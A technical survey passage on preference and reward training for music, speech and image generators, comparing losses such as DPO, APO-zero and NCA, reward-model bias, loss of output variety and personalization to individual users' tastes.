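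TuneJury trains only 2.8 million parameters, using the Bradley–Terry loss, on top of the outputs of two existing networks, CLAP and the music network MERT. It correctly predicted 70.9% of choices in held-out pairs, compared with 60% for MusicRL's scoring model on its own data. The tests aren't equally hard, because MusicRL's two clips always came from the same generator, whereas TuneJury's test includes many generators. The SongEval pairs also had to differ by at least half a point in their average ratings, and TuneJury got 91% of them right, compared with 67% of the AIME pairs.

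Two of the researchers labeled 30 Music Arena pairs. They matched the public's votes 63% and 70% of the time but agreed with each other on 87% of the pairs. The sample is tiny, but people with a similar background may share a taste that the public doesn't, which is a reason to be cautious about replacing users' choices with a few experts' judgments.

Removing the prompt from TuneJury's input made no clear difference on the held-out pairs, and the prompt hardly mattered in MusicRL either. On a separate set of rated clips, TuneJury's scores had a rank correlation of 0.61 with people's ratings of musicality but only 0.25 with their ratings of text match. The training data partly explain this, since the MusicPrefs annotators never saw the prompts and the SongEval data don't include any.

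Machine-made labels can also help train scoring models. CMI-RM, an alternative to TuneJury, was trained on about 6,600 human-labeled pairs and 110,000 labels from a language model. It correctly predicted 73.4% of votes in a Music Arena test, compared with 71.9% for TuneJury, which used more human-labeled pairs and no machine-made labels. The two models differ in other ways, so the result doesn't show how many machine-made labels it takes to match one human label.

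Kim and colleagues also used TuneJury to train a generator, without a DPO loss. They generated 900 clips, kept the 90 that TuneJury scored highest, and used these for supervised fine-tuning, which raised the average score from −0.26 to as much as 0.15. But the clips generated after fine-tuning were further from a collection of real music, and repeating the procedure for several rounds lowered the score again.

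In a competition entry, *Improving Text-to-Music Generation with Human Preference Rewards*, a related team (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first trained a generator that takes a desired TuneJury score as an extra input. Fine-tuning the generator on its own best clips then raised its average TuneJury score from 0.03 to 0.52. Training with TangoFlux's DPO-style loss on 2,000 pairs ranked by CLAP changed almost nothing, leaving the TuneJury score at 0.53 and moving the CLAP score from 0.283 to 0.285. StepFun improved its model with about as many pairs ranked by experts, but the generators are too different to tell whether the expert rankings explain the better result.

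The competition entry was also affected by a flaw in the scoring model, TuneJury, which tends to give higher scores to music with vocals. The competition was for instrumental music, but a generator trained on TuneJury's scores for full recordings learned to add voice-like sounds when asked for a high score. Its Fréchet distance was 0.515, compared with 0.337 when TuneJury scored versions of the recordings with the vocals removed. Voice-like sounds still appeared occasionally after this change, and the team ran every clip through a vocal remover three times before submitting it.

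## Speech generators trained to prefer recordings or a stronger model's speech

Developers can build preference pairs for speech without asking anyone to judge them, a shortcut that music doesn't offer, because large collections of recordings of people reading known texts already exist. They can have a generator read the same text, then label the human recording as preferred and the generator's version as rejected.

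*SpeechAlign* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) trained a speech generator this way. The generator has two parts. The first reads the text and produces the coarsest of eight layers of audio tokens, and the second fills in the other seven, copying a voice from a three-second sample. The second part learned from the coarse tokens of real recordings, but in use it receives the first part's tokens, which are different. Its word error rate was 5.9% with the recordings' tokens and 7.2% with the first part's. Preference training was meant to close this gap.

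Zhang and colleagues considered it impractical to have people choose the preferred outputs, because people can't judge tokens directly, annotators disagree about speech, and collecting many labels is difficult. They took 50,000 recordings from LibriSpeech, a collection of audiobook readings, and used their coarse tokens as the preferred outputs. To check the labels, they converted 100 pairs of recorded and generated tokens to sound. People preferred the recording's version in 71% of the pairs and the generator's in 8%, with ties in the rest.

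They then ran three rounds of DPO, using the current model to generate new rejected speech before each one, much as TangoFlux renews its pairs. The word error rate fell from 7.2% to 6.0% on LibriSpeech and from 8.8% to 7.9% with speakers from another collection. Supervised fine-tuning on the same recordings raised the two rates to 8.0% and 9.8%, so the improvement depended on the rejected speech. Listeners' average rating of speech quality rose from 3.20 to 3.73 out of 5 after three rounds of DPO. A fourth round made the speech worse, possibly because the rejected speech had become too similar to the recordings.

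### What encoding does to a recording

In October 2026, Vu and colleagues tested how reliably such pairs help. They call the source of the preferred speech the expert and the generator being trained the student. The rejected speech always came from the student. The students were two openly available generators, CosyVoice (300 million parameters) and GPT-SoVITS. The experts were LibriTTS, another collection of audiobook recordings, and Qwen3-TTS, a generator from Alibaba with 1.7 billion parameters. Each combination of student and expert had about 36,000 training texts.

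A student can learn only from tokens in its own vocabulary, so its encoder must first convert the expert's speech into those tokens. Anything the tokens can't represent is lost, sometimes including the difference between two similar sounds.

The recordings started with only a small lead over CosyVoice. Their word error rate on the test texts was 3.40%, compared with CosyVoice's 3.87%, and encoding removed most of the difference. Speech from Qwen3-TTS kept its larger lead on another set of texts, where encoding raised its error rate only from 2.7% to 2.9%, still well below CosyVoice's 4.2%. A generator may also pronounce words more regularly than hundreds of human readers do, which would make its speech easier to encode, but the study didn't test this.

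Encoding also changed how the recordings sounded. NISQA, a network that predicts listeners' ratings of speech quality, predicted 4.07 for the recordings before encoding and 4.35 afterward, almost the same as CosyVoice's 4.36. The decoder seems to replace the original sound with a cleaner one of its own. The two clips in a pair meant to contrast a person with a machine are therefore about equal in quality, at least by these measures. In SpeechAlign, the recordings' tokens kept a clear advantage, which may be why the same idea worked better there.

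### Four losses

All four losses in the study start from the same score, which measures how much more probable a clip has become since training began:

u = β · log(p(x|c) / p_ref(x|c))

The DPO loss is −log σ(u_w − u_l), where u_w is the score of the preferred clip and u_l is the score of the rejected one. Weighted preference optimization (WPO) multiplies this loss by a weight that is larger when the student assigns both clips a higher probability. Pairs that resemble the student's current output therefore count more, but the loss still depends on the difference between the two scores.

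The other two losses treat the clips separately. Anchored preference optimization, in the version called APO-zero, uses

L = 1 − σ(u_w) + σ(u_l)

The first part falls only when the preferred clip becomes more probable, and the last part falls only when the rejected clip becomes less probable. Noise contrastive alignment (NCA) uses

L = −log σ(u_w) − ½ · log σ(−u_w) − ½ · log σ(−u_l)

The first term of the loss raises the preferred clip's score, and the second stops the rise at u_w = log 2. With β = 0.1, the whole clip is then about 1,000 times as probable as before. For a clip of 200 tokens, that is an increase of only about 3.5% per token.

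The table compares the losses for two possible results of training. In the first, both clips have become less probable, but the rejected clip's probability has fallen further. In the second, the preferred clip has become more probable and the rejected one less probable.

| Loss | Before training | u_w = −1, u_l = −5 | u_w = 1, u_l = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.69 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| APO-zero | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.54 |
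| NCA | 1.39 | 1.47 | 1.13 |

DPO gives the first result a lower loss because its margin is wider. APO-zero and NCA give the second a lower loss, and NCA gives the first a higher loss than the model had before preference training. Image generators have the same problem with DPO when the error on preferred pictures rises.

### Lowering β

Vu and colleagues trained CosyVoice on the recordings with each loss at two values of β. They measured word error rates on LibriTTS and SEED, a separate test of English speech. The last two columns give the average change in log-probability per token for the expert's speech and for speech the student generated before training.

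| Loss | β | Errors, LibriTTS | Errors, SEED | Expert's speech | Student's earlier speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 3.87% | 4.27% | – | – |
| DPO | 0.1 | 4.59% | 6.33% | −0.35 | −1.45 |
| DPO | 0.01 | 29.78% | 63.02% | −3.47 | −22.30 |
| WPO | 0.1 | 4.81% | 6.58% | −0.30 | −1.19 |
| WPO | 0.01 | 25.57% | 49.08% | −3.47 | −8.45 |
| APO-zero | 0.1 | 3.73% | 3.70% | +0.08 | −0.52 |
| APO-zero | 0.01 | 3.77% | 3.77% | +0.06 | −9.24 |
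| NCA | 0.1 | 3.76% | 3.74% | +0.03 | −0.42 |
| NCA | 0.01 | 3.67% | 3.39% | +0.06 | −7.08 |

A smaller β lets the model change more during training, and under DPO and WPO these larger changes ruined the speech. At β = 0.01, DPO made each token of the expert's speech about 32 times less probable on average. APO-zero and NCA also lowered the probability of the student's earlier speech much further, but they kept the expert's speech slightly more probable than before, and the new speech remained intelligible.

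Even at β = 0.1, DPO and WPO made CosyVoice worse. The gains from APO-zero and NCA were small on LibriTTS and somewhat larger on SEED. Testing only two values of β doesn't show where each loss becomes unstable, and the same β may not produce equally strong updates under different losses.

### Why a better fit to the expert didn't predict better speech

In the table, the probability of the expert's speech rose in every run that improved intelligibility and fell in every run that damaged it. This pattern did not hold in other combinations of student and expert, so the probability may not be a reliable way to monitor training.

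When CosyVoice learned from Qwen3-TTS with DPO at β = 0.1, the expert's speech became less probable, by 0.32 per token. The word error rate nevertheless fell from 3.87% to 3.27% on LibriTTS and from 4.27% to 2.60% on SEED. The opposite happened when GPT-SoVITS learned from the recordings with APO-zero. The recordings became more probable, by 0.14 per token, but the error rate on LibriTTS rose from 9.50% to 11.78%. (On SEED, it fell.)

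One possible reason is that this measure covers only the expert's exact sequence of tokens, and a student can shift probability to the many other sequences that would also be clear speech. Another is that the student is measured while predicting each token from the expert's previous tokens, but in use it continues from its own, so one early mistake can lead to others. The study doesn't test either explanation.

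### The gradual route

An expert's speech may be too unlike the student's own for the student to learn from it directly. Vu and colleagues therefore introduced the expert's speech gradually, in a method called Bridge. In the first half of training, the preferred clip opens with the expert's tokens and the student generates the rest, while the rejected clip is entirely the student's. The expert's share of the preferred clip ranged from 40% to 80%, depending on the student and expert. At 60% of a 200-token clip, for example, the student continues from token 121. In the second half, the preferred clip is the expert's whole clip, and the partly trained student generates new rejected speech.

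The table gives word error rates on LibriTTS for DPO with β = 0.1. Direct training used the expert's full clips throughout.

| Student | Expert | Before training | Direct | Bridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosyVoice | recordings | 3.87% | 4.59% | 4.26% |
| CosyVoice | Qwen3-TTS | 3.87% | 3.27% | 4.27% |
| GPT-SoVITS | recordings | 9.50% | 18.12% | 9.50% |
| GPT-SoVITS | Qwen3-TTS | 9.50% | 7.54% | 7.01% |

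With recordings as the expert, Bridge reduced or removed the damage from direct DPO but didn't improve on the original student. For three of the four losses, GPT-SoVITS trained with Bridge on the recordings had exactly the same LibriTTS scores as the original model for errors, voice similarity and predicted quality, even though its probabilities and SEED scores had changed. This match is unlikely to be a coincidence and may indicate an evaluation error, so the result needs checking.

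With Qwen3-TTS as the expert, CosyVoice's error rate on 1,000 test clips fell from 3.91% to 3.19% in the first half of Bridge training, then rose to 4.23% in the second. The rejected speech in the second half came from the improved student, so DPO may have pushed the student away from speech that was already good. Students trained with APO-zero or NCA kept their gains. The study can't isolate the cause, because the preferred clips, the rejected clips and the optimizer state all changed at the halfway point.

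All of these results come from automatic measures, so the study doesn't establish which version listeners would prefer. CosyVoice's speech scored 4.48 on NISQA and the LibriTTS recordings scored 4.15, but the difference may reflect background noise in the recordings more than how people read.

### Ranking the student's own speech

Developers can also rank several clips from the student instead of using an expert. Vu and colleagues cite earlier studies in which pairs made this way worked better than pairs with recordings as the preferred speech. They report a similar finding from *Preference Optimization for Non-Verbal Vocalization Synthesis* (2026), which deals with sounds such as laughter. Its basic method ranks the student's clips with a recognizer that transcribes these sounds as well as words.

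*Direct Preference Optimization for Speech Autoregressive Diffusion Models* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) used ranked clips to train DiTAR, a 400-million-parameter generator that combines token prediction with diffusion. Each token is a list of continuous numbers instead of an entry from a fixed vocabulary. One part of the network processes the tokens so far, and another produces the next token by removing noise. The exact probability of a clip is therefore as hard to compute as the probability of an image from a diffusion model.

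The ARDM-DPO loss extends the Diffusion-DPO derivation to a path through every denoising step of every token. It has the same form as the flow-matching loss for images, but it averages the velocity error over all the tokens in a clip, with each prediction conditioned on the clean tokens before it. Averaging lets the loss compare clips of different lengths.

Liu and colleagues first tried to make the speech less monotonous. DiTAR generated 32 clips for each text and voice sample, and the clips with the most and least pitch variation formed the preference pair. After 200 training steps, measured pitch variation had risen from 14.2 to 29.2. Choosing the most varied of 64 clips from the original model gave 26.6, and repeated supervised fine-tuning on the most varied clips gave 20.1.

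Twenty listeners found the trained model more expressive in 85% of comparisons. For naturalness they mostly declared a tie, but the trained model lost 13.5% of comparisons and won 5%. Longer training made the voice less similar to the sample. It also tended to raise the errors on both preferred and rejected speech, as it does in image generators. Liu and colleagues recommend stopping training early.

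The second experiment used long Chinese texts with repeated phrases, which often make generators skip or add words. Training on pairs ranked for intelligibility cut the character error rate from 8.37% to 6.32%, and listeners noticed almost no change in naturalness or voice. The training took 9,000 steps with β set to 1,600. A β of 400 or less increased the errors within 300 steps.

*AlignDPO* (Zhou, Turbitt and colleagues, 2026) adds a term to the DPO loss that, like part of APO-zero or NCA, depends only on the preferred speech. The term trains the parts of the network that track the current position in the text to move steadily from left to right. The word error rate of a 530-million-parameter generator fell from 14.2% before preference training to 7.0% with plain DPO and 5.2% with the extra term.

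Applying the term to both rejected and preferred speech, rather than to preferred speech alone, made no clear difference on ordinary sentences but raised the error rate on long, difficult texts from 27.0% to 30.2%. Rejected clips often skip or repeat words, so training the network to track the text through them can teach it the wrong positions in the text.

Fifteen listeners then compared clips without skipped, repeated or invented words. They preferred the full method to plain DPO in 46% of comparisons, preferred plain DPO in 34%, and had no preference in the rest. When the full method was compared with the original model, the figures were 55% and 28%. Automatic ranking can therefore produce an improvement that listeners notice, even when both models read the words correctly.

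### Leaving audio tokens out of the loss

*Step-Audio-AQAA* (2025) describes a 130-billion-parameter model from StepFun that answers spoken questions aloud. Its output alternates between 10 text tokens and 15 audio tokens, so the model writes part of the answer just before speaking it. When the team applied DPO to all the tokens, the speech sometimes no longer matched the text. They suspected that DPO had damaged the model's ability to produce speech.

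They therefore left the audio tokens out of the margin:

m = Σ log(p(token) / p_ref(token)) over the text tokens of the preferred answer − the same sum for the rejected answer

Each probability still depends on all the earlier tokens, including the audio, but the loss no longer directly raises or lowers the probability of any audio token. Training can still change the voice, because the same weights produce text and audio. This loss suits preferences about what an answer says, but it is poorly suited to teaching tone or emotion, since two answers with the same words and different voices would provide very little training signal.

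The team made the released model by averaging the weights of three copies, two from supervised fine-tuning and one from DPO, with the DPO copy given a share of only 1/11. Human evaluators compared the final model with rival systems, but the team reports no comparison with and without DPO, so how much the masked loss helped is unknown.

### What listeners thought of a stronger model's speech

Human judgments of speech are costly but feasible to collect. *GSRM* (2026), for example, trains a scoring model on people's ratings of how natural synthetic conversations sound, using 3,263 training samples.

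Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Post-Training for Expressive Zero-Shot Text-to-Speech*, used human ratings to test a generator trained on a stronger model's speech. The generator was Qwen3-TTS, one of the experts in the study by Vu and colleagues. It can copy a voice from a short sample, but if the sample's delivery is flat, it copies that too. The researchers wanted it to keep the voice and adapt the delivery to the text.

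The researchers used speech from Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS as preferred and the student model's speech as rejected. Another Gemini model checked that the preferred clip was more expressive and better suited to the text. The first dataset had 150,000 clips in 30 voices. For the second, they used voice conversion to vary the voices in Gemini's speech, which produced 20,000 pairs in 500 voices.

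Two more training stages followed DPO on the second set. The first used group sequence policy optimization (GSPO), a relative of GRPO, to reward expressiveness, sound quality, correct words and voice similarity together. The second was self-distillation, in which the model learned to predict from a flat voice sample what it would have predicted from an expressive one. The table shows an automatic emotion score and listeners' average ratings on a scale of 1 to 5.

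| Training | Emotion score | Expressiveness | Naturalness | Voice similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 18.5 | 3.40 | 4.15 | 4.00 |
| supervised, 30 voices | 59.5 | 3.60 | 4.05 | 3.90 |
| DPO, 30 voices | 30.6 | 3.60 | 3.95 | 3.95 |
| DPO, 500 voices | 66.8 | 3.70 | 3.85 | 3.80 |
| DPO, 500 voices, then GSPO | 69.6 | 3.75 | 4.15 | 3.95 |
| all three stages | 81.2 | 3.75 | 4.00 | 3.80 |

Training with DPO on 500 voices made the speech more expressive but less natural, both by more than the ratings' margins of error. Listeners also found the voice less similar to the sample. GSPO restored naturalness without reducing expressiveness, probably because its reward included sound quality as well as delivery.

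The emotion score greatly exaggerated some differences. With 30 voices, supervised fine-tuning scored almost twice as high as DPO, but listeners rated the two equally expressive. From the original model to the final one, the score more than quadrupled while the expressiveness rating rose by about a third of a point.

Twenty listeners also compared speech from the final model and the original, which were both given the same flat voice samples. They preferred the final model in 67% of comparisons and the original in 26%, even though the whole procedure had made the speech slightly less natural. The comparison doesn't separate the effect of learning to prefer Gemini's speech from that of the two later stages.

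## Loss of variety and differences in taste between people

Listeners in Hu and colleagues' test chose the original Qwen3-TTS over the more expressive fine-tuned model about a quarter of the time. Some of those choices were probably due to chance, and some may have come from listeners who like a plainer delivery. A win rate doesn't separate the two, and a developer who releases the winning model gives it to everyone. Training toward one average taste can therefore leave some people worse off. It can also make a generator's outputs more alike, which is easier to measure than whether some people are worse off.

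### Preference mode collapse

*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "preference mode collapse" for a generator earning high scores with a narrow range of pictures, such as portraits that all have nearly the same face. Its benchmark, DivGenBench, has 3,200 prompts, 800 each for variety in faces, artistic styles, layout and tone. Most of the prompts specify the variation, such as an elderly South Asian woman with arched eyebrows or a fire hydrant painted in the Rococo style.

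For faces, a recognition network turns each portrait into a list of numbers, and the score is the average similarity between portraits. A lower score means more variety. For styles, another network matches each generated picture to the closest painting in a large collection, and the score estimates how much of the collection the generator would eventually match, relative to a test set of real paintings. For layout, a detector draws boxes around the objects in several pictures made from one prompt, and the score is 1 minus the average overlap. The tonal score adds up the standard deviations of the pictures' saturation, brightness and contrast.

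Chen and colleagues trained FLUX.1-dev with several methods, using HPSv2.1 as the scoring model, either alone or with CLIP. SRPO and their own method, D²-Align, follow the scoring model's gradient instead of using GRPO. The last column gives the HPSv2.1 score on ordinary prompts.

| Method | Reward | Face similarity | Style coverage | Layout variety | Tonal variety | HPSv2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
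| none | – | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 | 0.310 |
| DanceGRPO | HPSv2.1 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 | 0.361 |
| Flow-GRPO | HPSv2.1 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 | 0.367 |
| SRPO | HPSv2.1 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 | 0.296 |
| D²-Align | HPSv2.1, corrected | 0.251 | 0.253 | 0.636 | 0.412 | 0.343 |
| DanceGRPO | HPSv2.1 and CLIP | 0.252 | 0.108 | 0.523 | 0.344 | 0.333 |
| Flow-GRPO | HPSv2.1 and CLIP | 0.276 | 0.133 | 0.506 | 0.316 | 0.343 |

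With HPSv2.1 as the only reward, Flow-GRPO lost three quarters of the original model's style coverage and almost 60% of its tonal variety, while DanceGRPO lost 27% and 37%. The two methods with the highest HPSv2.1 scores also produced the least varied images. Adding CLIP to the reward restored part of Flow-GRPO's variety on all four measures, presumably because CLIP gives lower scores to pictures that don't match the requested style.

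People also noticed the loss of variety. Twenty evaluators looked at 80 sets of pictures and chose which of five models best delivered the requested variety. For tone, they chose the original FLUX.1-dev 26.7% of the time, DanceGRPO 10.3% and Flow-GRPO 7.7%. Random choice would have given each model 20%.

The loss function also affects variety in offline training. Wang and colleagues compared APO, their geometry-aware loss, with ordinary DPO by measuring how much pictures for the same prompt differed over the course of training. APO's pictures were more varied throughout, and the gap widened as training went on.

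### How D²-Align corrects the score

HPSv2.1 tends to overrate smooth, glossy pictures. Chen and colleagues noticed that adding the word "realistic" to the prompt lowered the score of such a picture, and they looked for a more general adjustment of the same kind. D²-Align adjusts text(c), the list of numbers that HPSv2.1 computes for the prompt, using a learned direction b that is the same for every prompt:

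e₊ = normalize(text(c) + b)

e₋ = normalize(text(c) − b)

corrected text = e₋ + ω · (e₊ − e₋)

With ω set to 1.5, the corrected text is text(c) + 2b, ignoring normalization. The corrected score is therefore roughly the ordinary score plus a bonus that depends on the picture but not on the prompt.

To learn b, they freeze the generator and train b for 3,000 steps to raise the corrected score of the generator's pictures. They then freeze b and train the generator on the corrected score for 20 steps. The paper presents b as a correction for the scoring model's bias, but no step in this procedure measures bias or collects human judgments. Because b is trained to raise the scores of the original generator's pictures, it probably captures features those pictures share. If so, the bonus partly pulls the generator back toward its original version, much as the usual penalty does.

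D²-Align also raised the HPSv2.1 score less than the GRPO methods did with the same scoring model, so milder training could explain some of its variety. However, the table weakens that explanation, because Flow-GRPO with the added CLIP reward ended at the same HPSv2.1 score as D²-Align, 0.343, and had less variety on all four measures.

### The argument that collapse is inevitable

Chen and colleagues blame the scoring model's biases. Jena, Taghibakhshi and colleagues (2024) had argued in *Elucidating Optimal Reward-Diversity Tradeoffs in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* that the objective itself causes collapse, even with a perfect scoring model. Suppose a generator can make three pictures for a prompt, and they score 9.0, 8.9 and 5.0. Its average score is 8.95 if it makes the best two equally often and 9.0 if it makes only the best one. Any probability it gives to another picture lowers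 the average, so a generator that maximizes the average score makes only one picture per prompt.

The proof assumes that the generator can produce any distribution of pictures, that training maximizes only the average score, and that the score has a sharp peak rather than a plateau of equally good pictures. With a plateau, every mixture of the top pictures has the same average score, so the objective permits variety but doesn't encourage it.

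Real training breaks the first assumption, because a network can't produce every possible distribution. Jena and colleagues nevertheless saw severe collapse even when they trained only a small set of added weights. The second assumption matters more. They apply the result to every fine-tuning algorithm, including DPO, but DPO is derived from an objective that penalizes leaving the reference model. The ideal generator under that objective still makes every picture that the reference model makes, though in different proportions. The proof also describes the end point of training, and developers can stop earlier. Stopping early may be how D²-Align keeps its variety, since its corrected score also has a peak that training could collapse onto.

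The penalty doesn't fully prevent the loss of variety. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), a study of language models, cites one finding that the penalized objective can itself have a target with a single peak, and another that the penalty can cause preferences to collapse. A single peak can arise when β is small, because a slight lead in score then becomes a large lead in probability.

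Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, look for causes of over-optimization in the training procedure instead. They suspect that scoring only the finished picture encourages overfitting, so they train a small critic network to estimate a separate reward for every denoising step. They also found that the critic's most active neurons tend to overfit to early experience, so they reset those neurons at regular intervals. They test for over-optimization by training on one scoring model and evaluating on others, but this method can miss biases that the scoring models share.

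### Mixing in the original generator

Jena and colleagues' remedy, annealed importance guidance, leaves the training alone and changes how the fine-tuned model generates pictures. Both the original and the fine-tuned model predict the noise, and the sampler uses a weighted average:

ε̂ = γ(t) · ε̂_original + (1 − γ(t)) · ε̂_tuned

The original model's weight, γ, is 1 at pure noise and falls to 0 at the finished picture. The early steps determine the pose and layout, so the original model supplies the variety in both. The fine-tuned model then adds the style and detail that raise the score. A penalty during training, by contrast, restrains every step, including the late ones where the new style appears.

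Tuning also takes less compute with this method. Jena and colleagues trained generators with different penalty strengths, and each attempt took 32 GPU-hours. A strength of 10 worked well for SDXL but ruined Stable Diffusion 1.4, which did best at 0.1. With guidance at generation time, a user can try another schedule for γ without retraining, though steps that mix the two models need a prediction from each.

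The Fréchet distance to the original model's pictures also penalizes wanted changes of style, so Jena and colleagues added a measure that compares how widely the two sets of pictures are spread, ignoring any shift between them. For generators trained on PickScore, their method gave the best combination of score and variety on every measure. The advantage was smaller with HPSv2.

In a test with 36 people and more than 1,500 votes, each person saw nine pictures from each of two versions of a generator. They favoured the mixed version over the plain fine-tuned one for variety and quality, with no loss in how well the pictures matched the prompt. The test didn't include a generator trained with a penalty.

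The remedy works only if a high-scoring image is close to what the original model had begun to generate. This is usually true for style but often false for object counts and positions, because late steps can't easily add a fourth giraffe to a layout with three. Jena and colleagues accordingly found little improvement in prompt matching.

### When less variety is a fault

Preference training is meant to remove some variety, such as hands drawn with six fingers. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* cites evidence that preference-tuned language models keep more variety among their good outputs, which a count over all outputs would miss. People may also want a consistent look, as when a designer needs twenty matching illustrations.

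DivGenBench avoids part of this difficulty because most of its prompts specify a particular face, style or tone. If the prompt calls for black and white, a glossy colour picture is wrong even if the user finds it attractive. But a layout prompt such as "A studio shot of three boats on a clean white background" doesn't specify where the boats go, so a user who wants one good picture loses nothing if the boats are always in a row.

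Neither automatic measures of variety nor comparisons of single pictures can settle the question for open prompts like this one. People may tire of a style by the tenth picture even if it wins every comparison. Jena and colleagues' test is more informative because people judged sets of nine. A better test would give each person several pictures per prompt and record how much they like their favourite. If training removed only bad pictures, nearly everyone should like their favourite at least as much as before. If it removed a style that some people love, those people would like their favourites less, even while the average rating rose.

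Existing evidence doesn't suggest that people simply prefer the narrow style. In another test by Chen and colleagues, 20 people saw one picture from each of the same five models for every one of 100 ordinary prompts. They chose the picture from D²-Align, the most varied model, 48.2% of the time. But D²-Align's largest lead was in detail, so the result doesn't show that people chose its pictures for their variety.

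### What pooled choices hide

Suppose 60% of people always prefer picture A and 40% always prefer picture B. A scoring model trained on their pooled choices learns to score A higher by log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. It predicts that each person will choose A 60% of the time, which is true of neither group. If the model's scores are used to pick a winner, the result is always A, which is wrong for 40% of people, whereas a model that accounted for each person's taste would be right for everyone.

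Fine-tuning can turn this weak preference into a strong one. Under the penalized objective, if the reference model makes A and B equally often, the ideal generator makes them in the ratio 1.5^(1/β) to 1. With β = 1 it makes A 60% of the time, which matches the share of people who prefer A. With β = 0.5 it makes A 69% of the time. With β = 0.1 the figure is 98%, so the output loses variety and the 40% who prefer B almost never see it.

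Even when most people hold each of several preferences, few may hold all of them. If 60% of people prefer vivid colours, 60% prefer realism and 60% prefer a cheerful mood, and these preferences are independent, only about 22% (0.6³) hold all three.

Pooling more data with one vote per pair can't show whether people firmly disagree or are undecided, a problem that also arose with the low agreement about music. To see disagreement, researchers need many people's judgments of the same picture or many judgments from the same person. Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues (2026) collected both in *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste*. Their dataset, PAMELA, has about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 pictures from FLUX.2 and Google's Nano Banana. About 200 people contributed ratings, with about 15 rating each picture.

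They trained a predictor that takes the picture, the prompt, and a person's age, gender and other details. It also learns a list of numbers for each person, representing taste that those details don't explain. For a newcomer who has rated 15 pictures, it uses the numbers of the five most similar people in the training data. It correctly predicted 66.3% of newcomers' preferences between two pictures, compared with 64.3% for HPSv3, which gives a picture the same score for everyone.

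The gain is only two points partly because people agree on many pairs. On pairs where two people had opposite preferences, any shared score gets exactly 50%, because it is right for one person and wrong for the other. On the same pairs, the personal predictor got 61.4% for people in its training data and 55.2% for newcomers. Individual taste is therefore partly predictable, but little of it can be learned from 15 ratings.

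### Fitting 631 people's choices

Pick-a-Pic records which user made each choice, which allows a larger test. Bai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Personalize at Test Time*, took the 631 users with the most preference pairs, set aside 50 pairs per user for testing and learned from the rest. Their method, PAT, describes every picture by 50 shared qualities and learns how much each user cares about them:

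r(user, c, x) = λ₁ · s₁(c, x) + … + λ₅₀ · s₅₀(c, x)

The s values describe the picture, and the λ values are the user's weights. Training fits the weights to the user's choices with the Bradley–Terry loss. Suppose there are only two qualities, and picture A scores 1 point higher than B for vividness and 0.5 lower for realism. For a user with weights of 1 for vividness and 0.2 for realism, A's weighted total is 0.9 higher than B's, so the user should choose A 71% of the time. For a user with weights of −0.5 and 1, A's total is 1 lower, so the user should choose A 27% of the time.

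The 50 qualities come from a list of about 512 visual attributes, such as art styles, moods and colour palettes, compiled for *ViPer*, an earlier personalization method. A vision-language model marked which attributes appeared in each of 50,000 pictures. A second network then compressed the 512 marks into 50 numbers, because a few dozen choices are too few to estimate 512 weights reliably. PAT also splits each user's weights into a part common to everyone and a personal deviation, and it penalizes large deviations. It alternates between fitting the weights and refining the shared qualities.

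PAT correctly predicted 77.1% of the held-out choices, compared with 69.5% when everyone had the same weights, so personal weights added 7.6 points. The gain ranged from 5.5 to 7.9 points across users with different amounts of data. Splitting the weights into common and personal parts added about a point for users with 21 to 30 training pairs but, surprisingly, nothing for those with 11 to 20.

Part of the gain may come from the weights fitting what a user wanted from one prompt, rather than the user's general taste. This could happen if a user's training and test pairs came from the same session, because consecutive pairs in Pick-a-Pic often share a picture and a prompt. Testing only on prompts that do not appear in the training pairs would rule this out.

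Bai and colleagues' method, PAT, tailors pictures to a user by leaving Stable Diffusion 3.5 unchanged and adjusting its starting noise 30 times, following the gradient of the user's score. Each adjustment requires a complete generation run, so a picture takes at least 30 times the usual computation. GPT-5.5 wrote a profile of each user's taste from 10 of their recorded choices. When it judged pictures against these profiles, it chose PAT's picture over the ordinary one in 63.0% of comparisons. General scorers such as PickScore and HPSv2 showed no consistent difference, so a general improvement in quality doesn't explain the result.

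None of the 631 users saw the new pictures. The comparison also doesn't include a version that adjusts the noise with shared weights, so the gain over a shared model has so far been shown only for predicting choices.

### Putting the user into the loss

A generator can also learn individual users' tastes during fine-tuning. Lamba and colleagues describe Personalized Preference Fine-tuning (PPD), in which a vision-language model turns a few of a user's choices into a list of numbers u. The generator receives u along with the prompt, so each denoising error in the Diffusion-DPO loss becomes e(x, c, u). If two users disagree about the same pair of pictures, the generator can then learn both preferences without one cancelling the other. The same generator works for all users, including new ones. In Bai and colleagues' reproduction, PPD beat ordinary Stable Diffusion 3.5 in 58.5% of comparisons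 judged by GPT-5.5. Adding a written taste profile to the prompt reached 55.7%, so most of the measured benefit did not require fine-tuning.

Training a separate generator for each person works less well. *ViPer* (2024) tried this with Stable Diffusion, scoring pictures by their similarity to a written description of the person's taste. This took a lot of computation, and longer training reduced the variety of the pictures. In severe cases, the generator ignored the prompt and produced the same high-scoring pictures every time. A personal score can therefore cause collapse just as a shared one can, as expected from Jena and colleagues' argument.

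A middle course is to group people and use one scoring model per group. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) lists the difficulties with this approach: people's tastes change, group membership can be unclear, small groups provide too little data, and large groups hide differences among their members.

Maerten and colleagues point out that most earlier personalization work relied on invented users. For example, the profiles in *Personalized Image Editing in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collaborative Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) include an "Imaginative Child" who likes unicorns and rainbows. Such profiles are probably easier to match than the less consistent tastes of real people.

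Maerten and colleagues therefore asked six real people to judge pictures tailored to them. A language model rewrote the prompts for FLUX.2-dev over several rounds, keeping the version whose picture scored highest. The ratings below are on an Elo scale and come from 7,650 comparisons.

| Score that guided the rewriting | Rating |
|---|---|
| the viewer's own predicted taste | 1,065 |
| another person's predicted taste | 1,038 |
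| none | 1,016 |
| HPSv3 | 959 |
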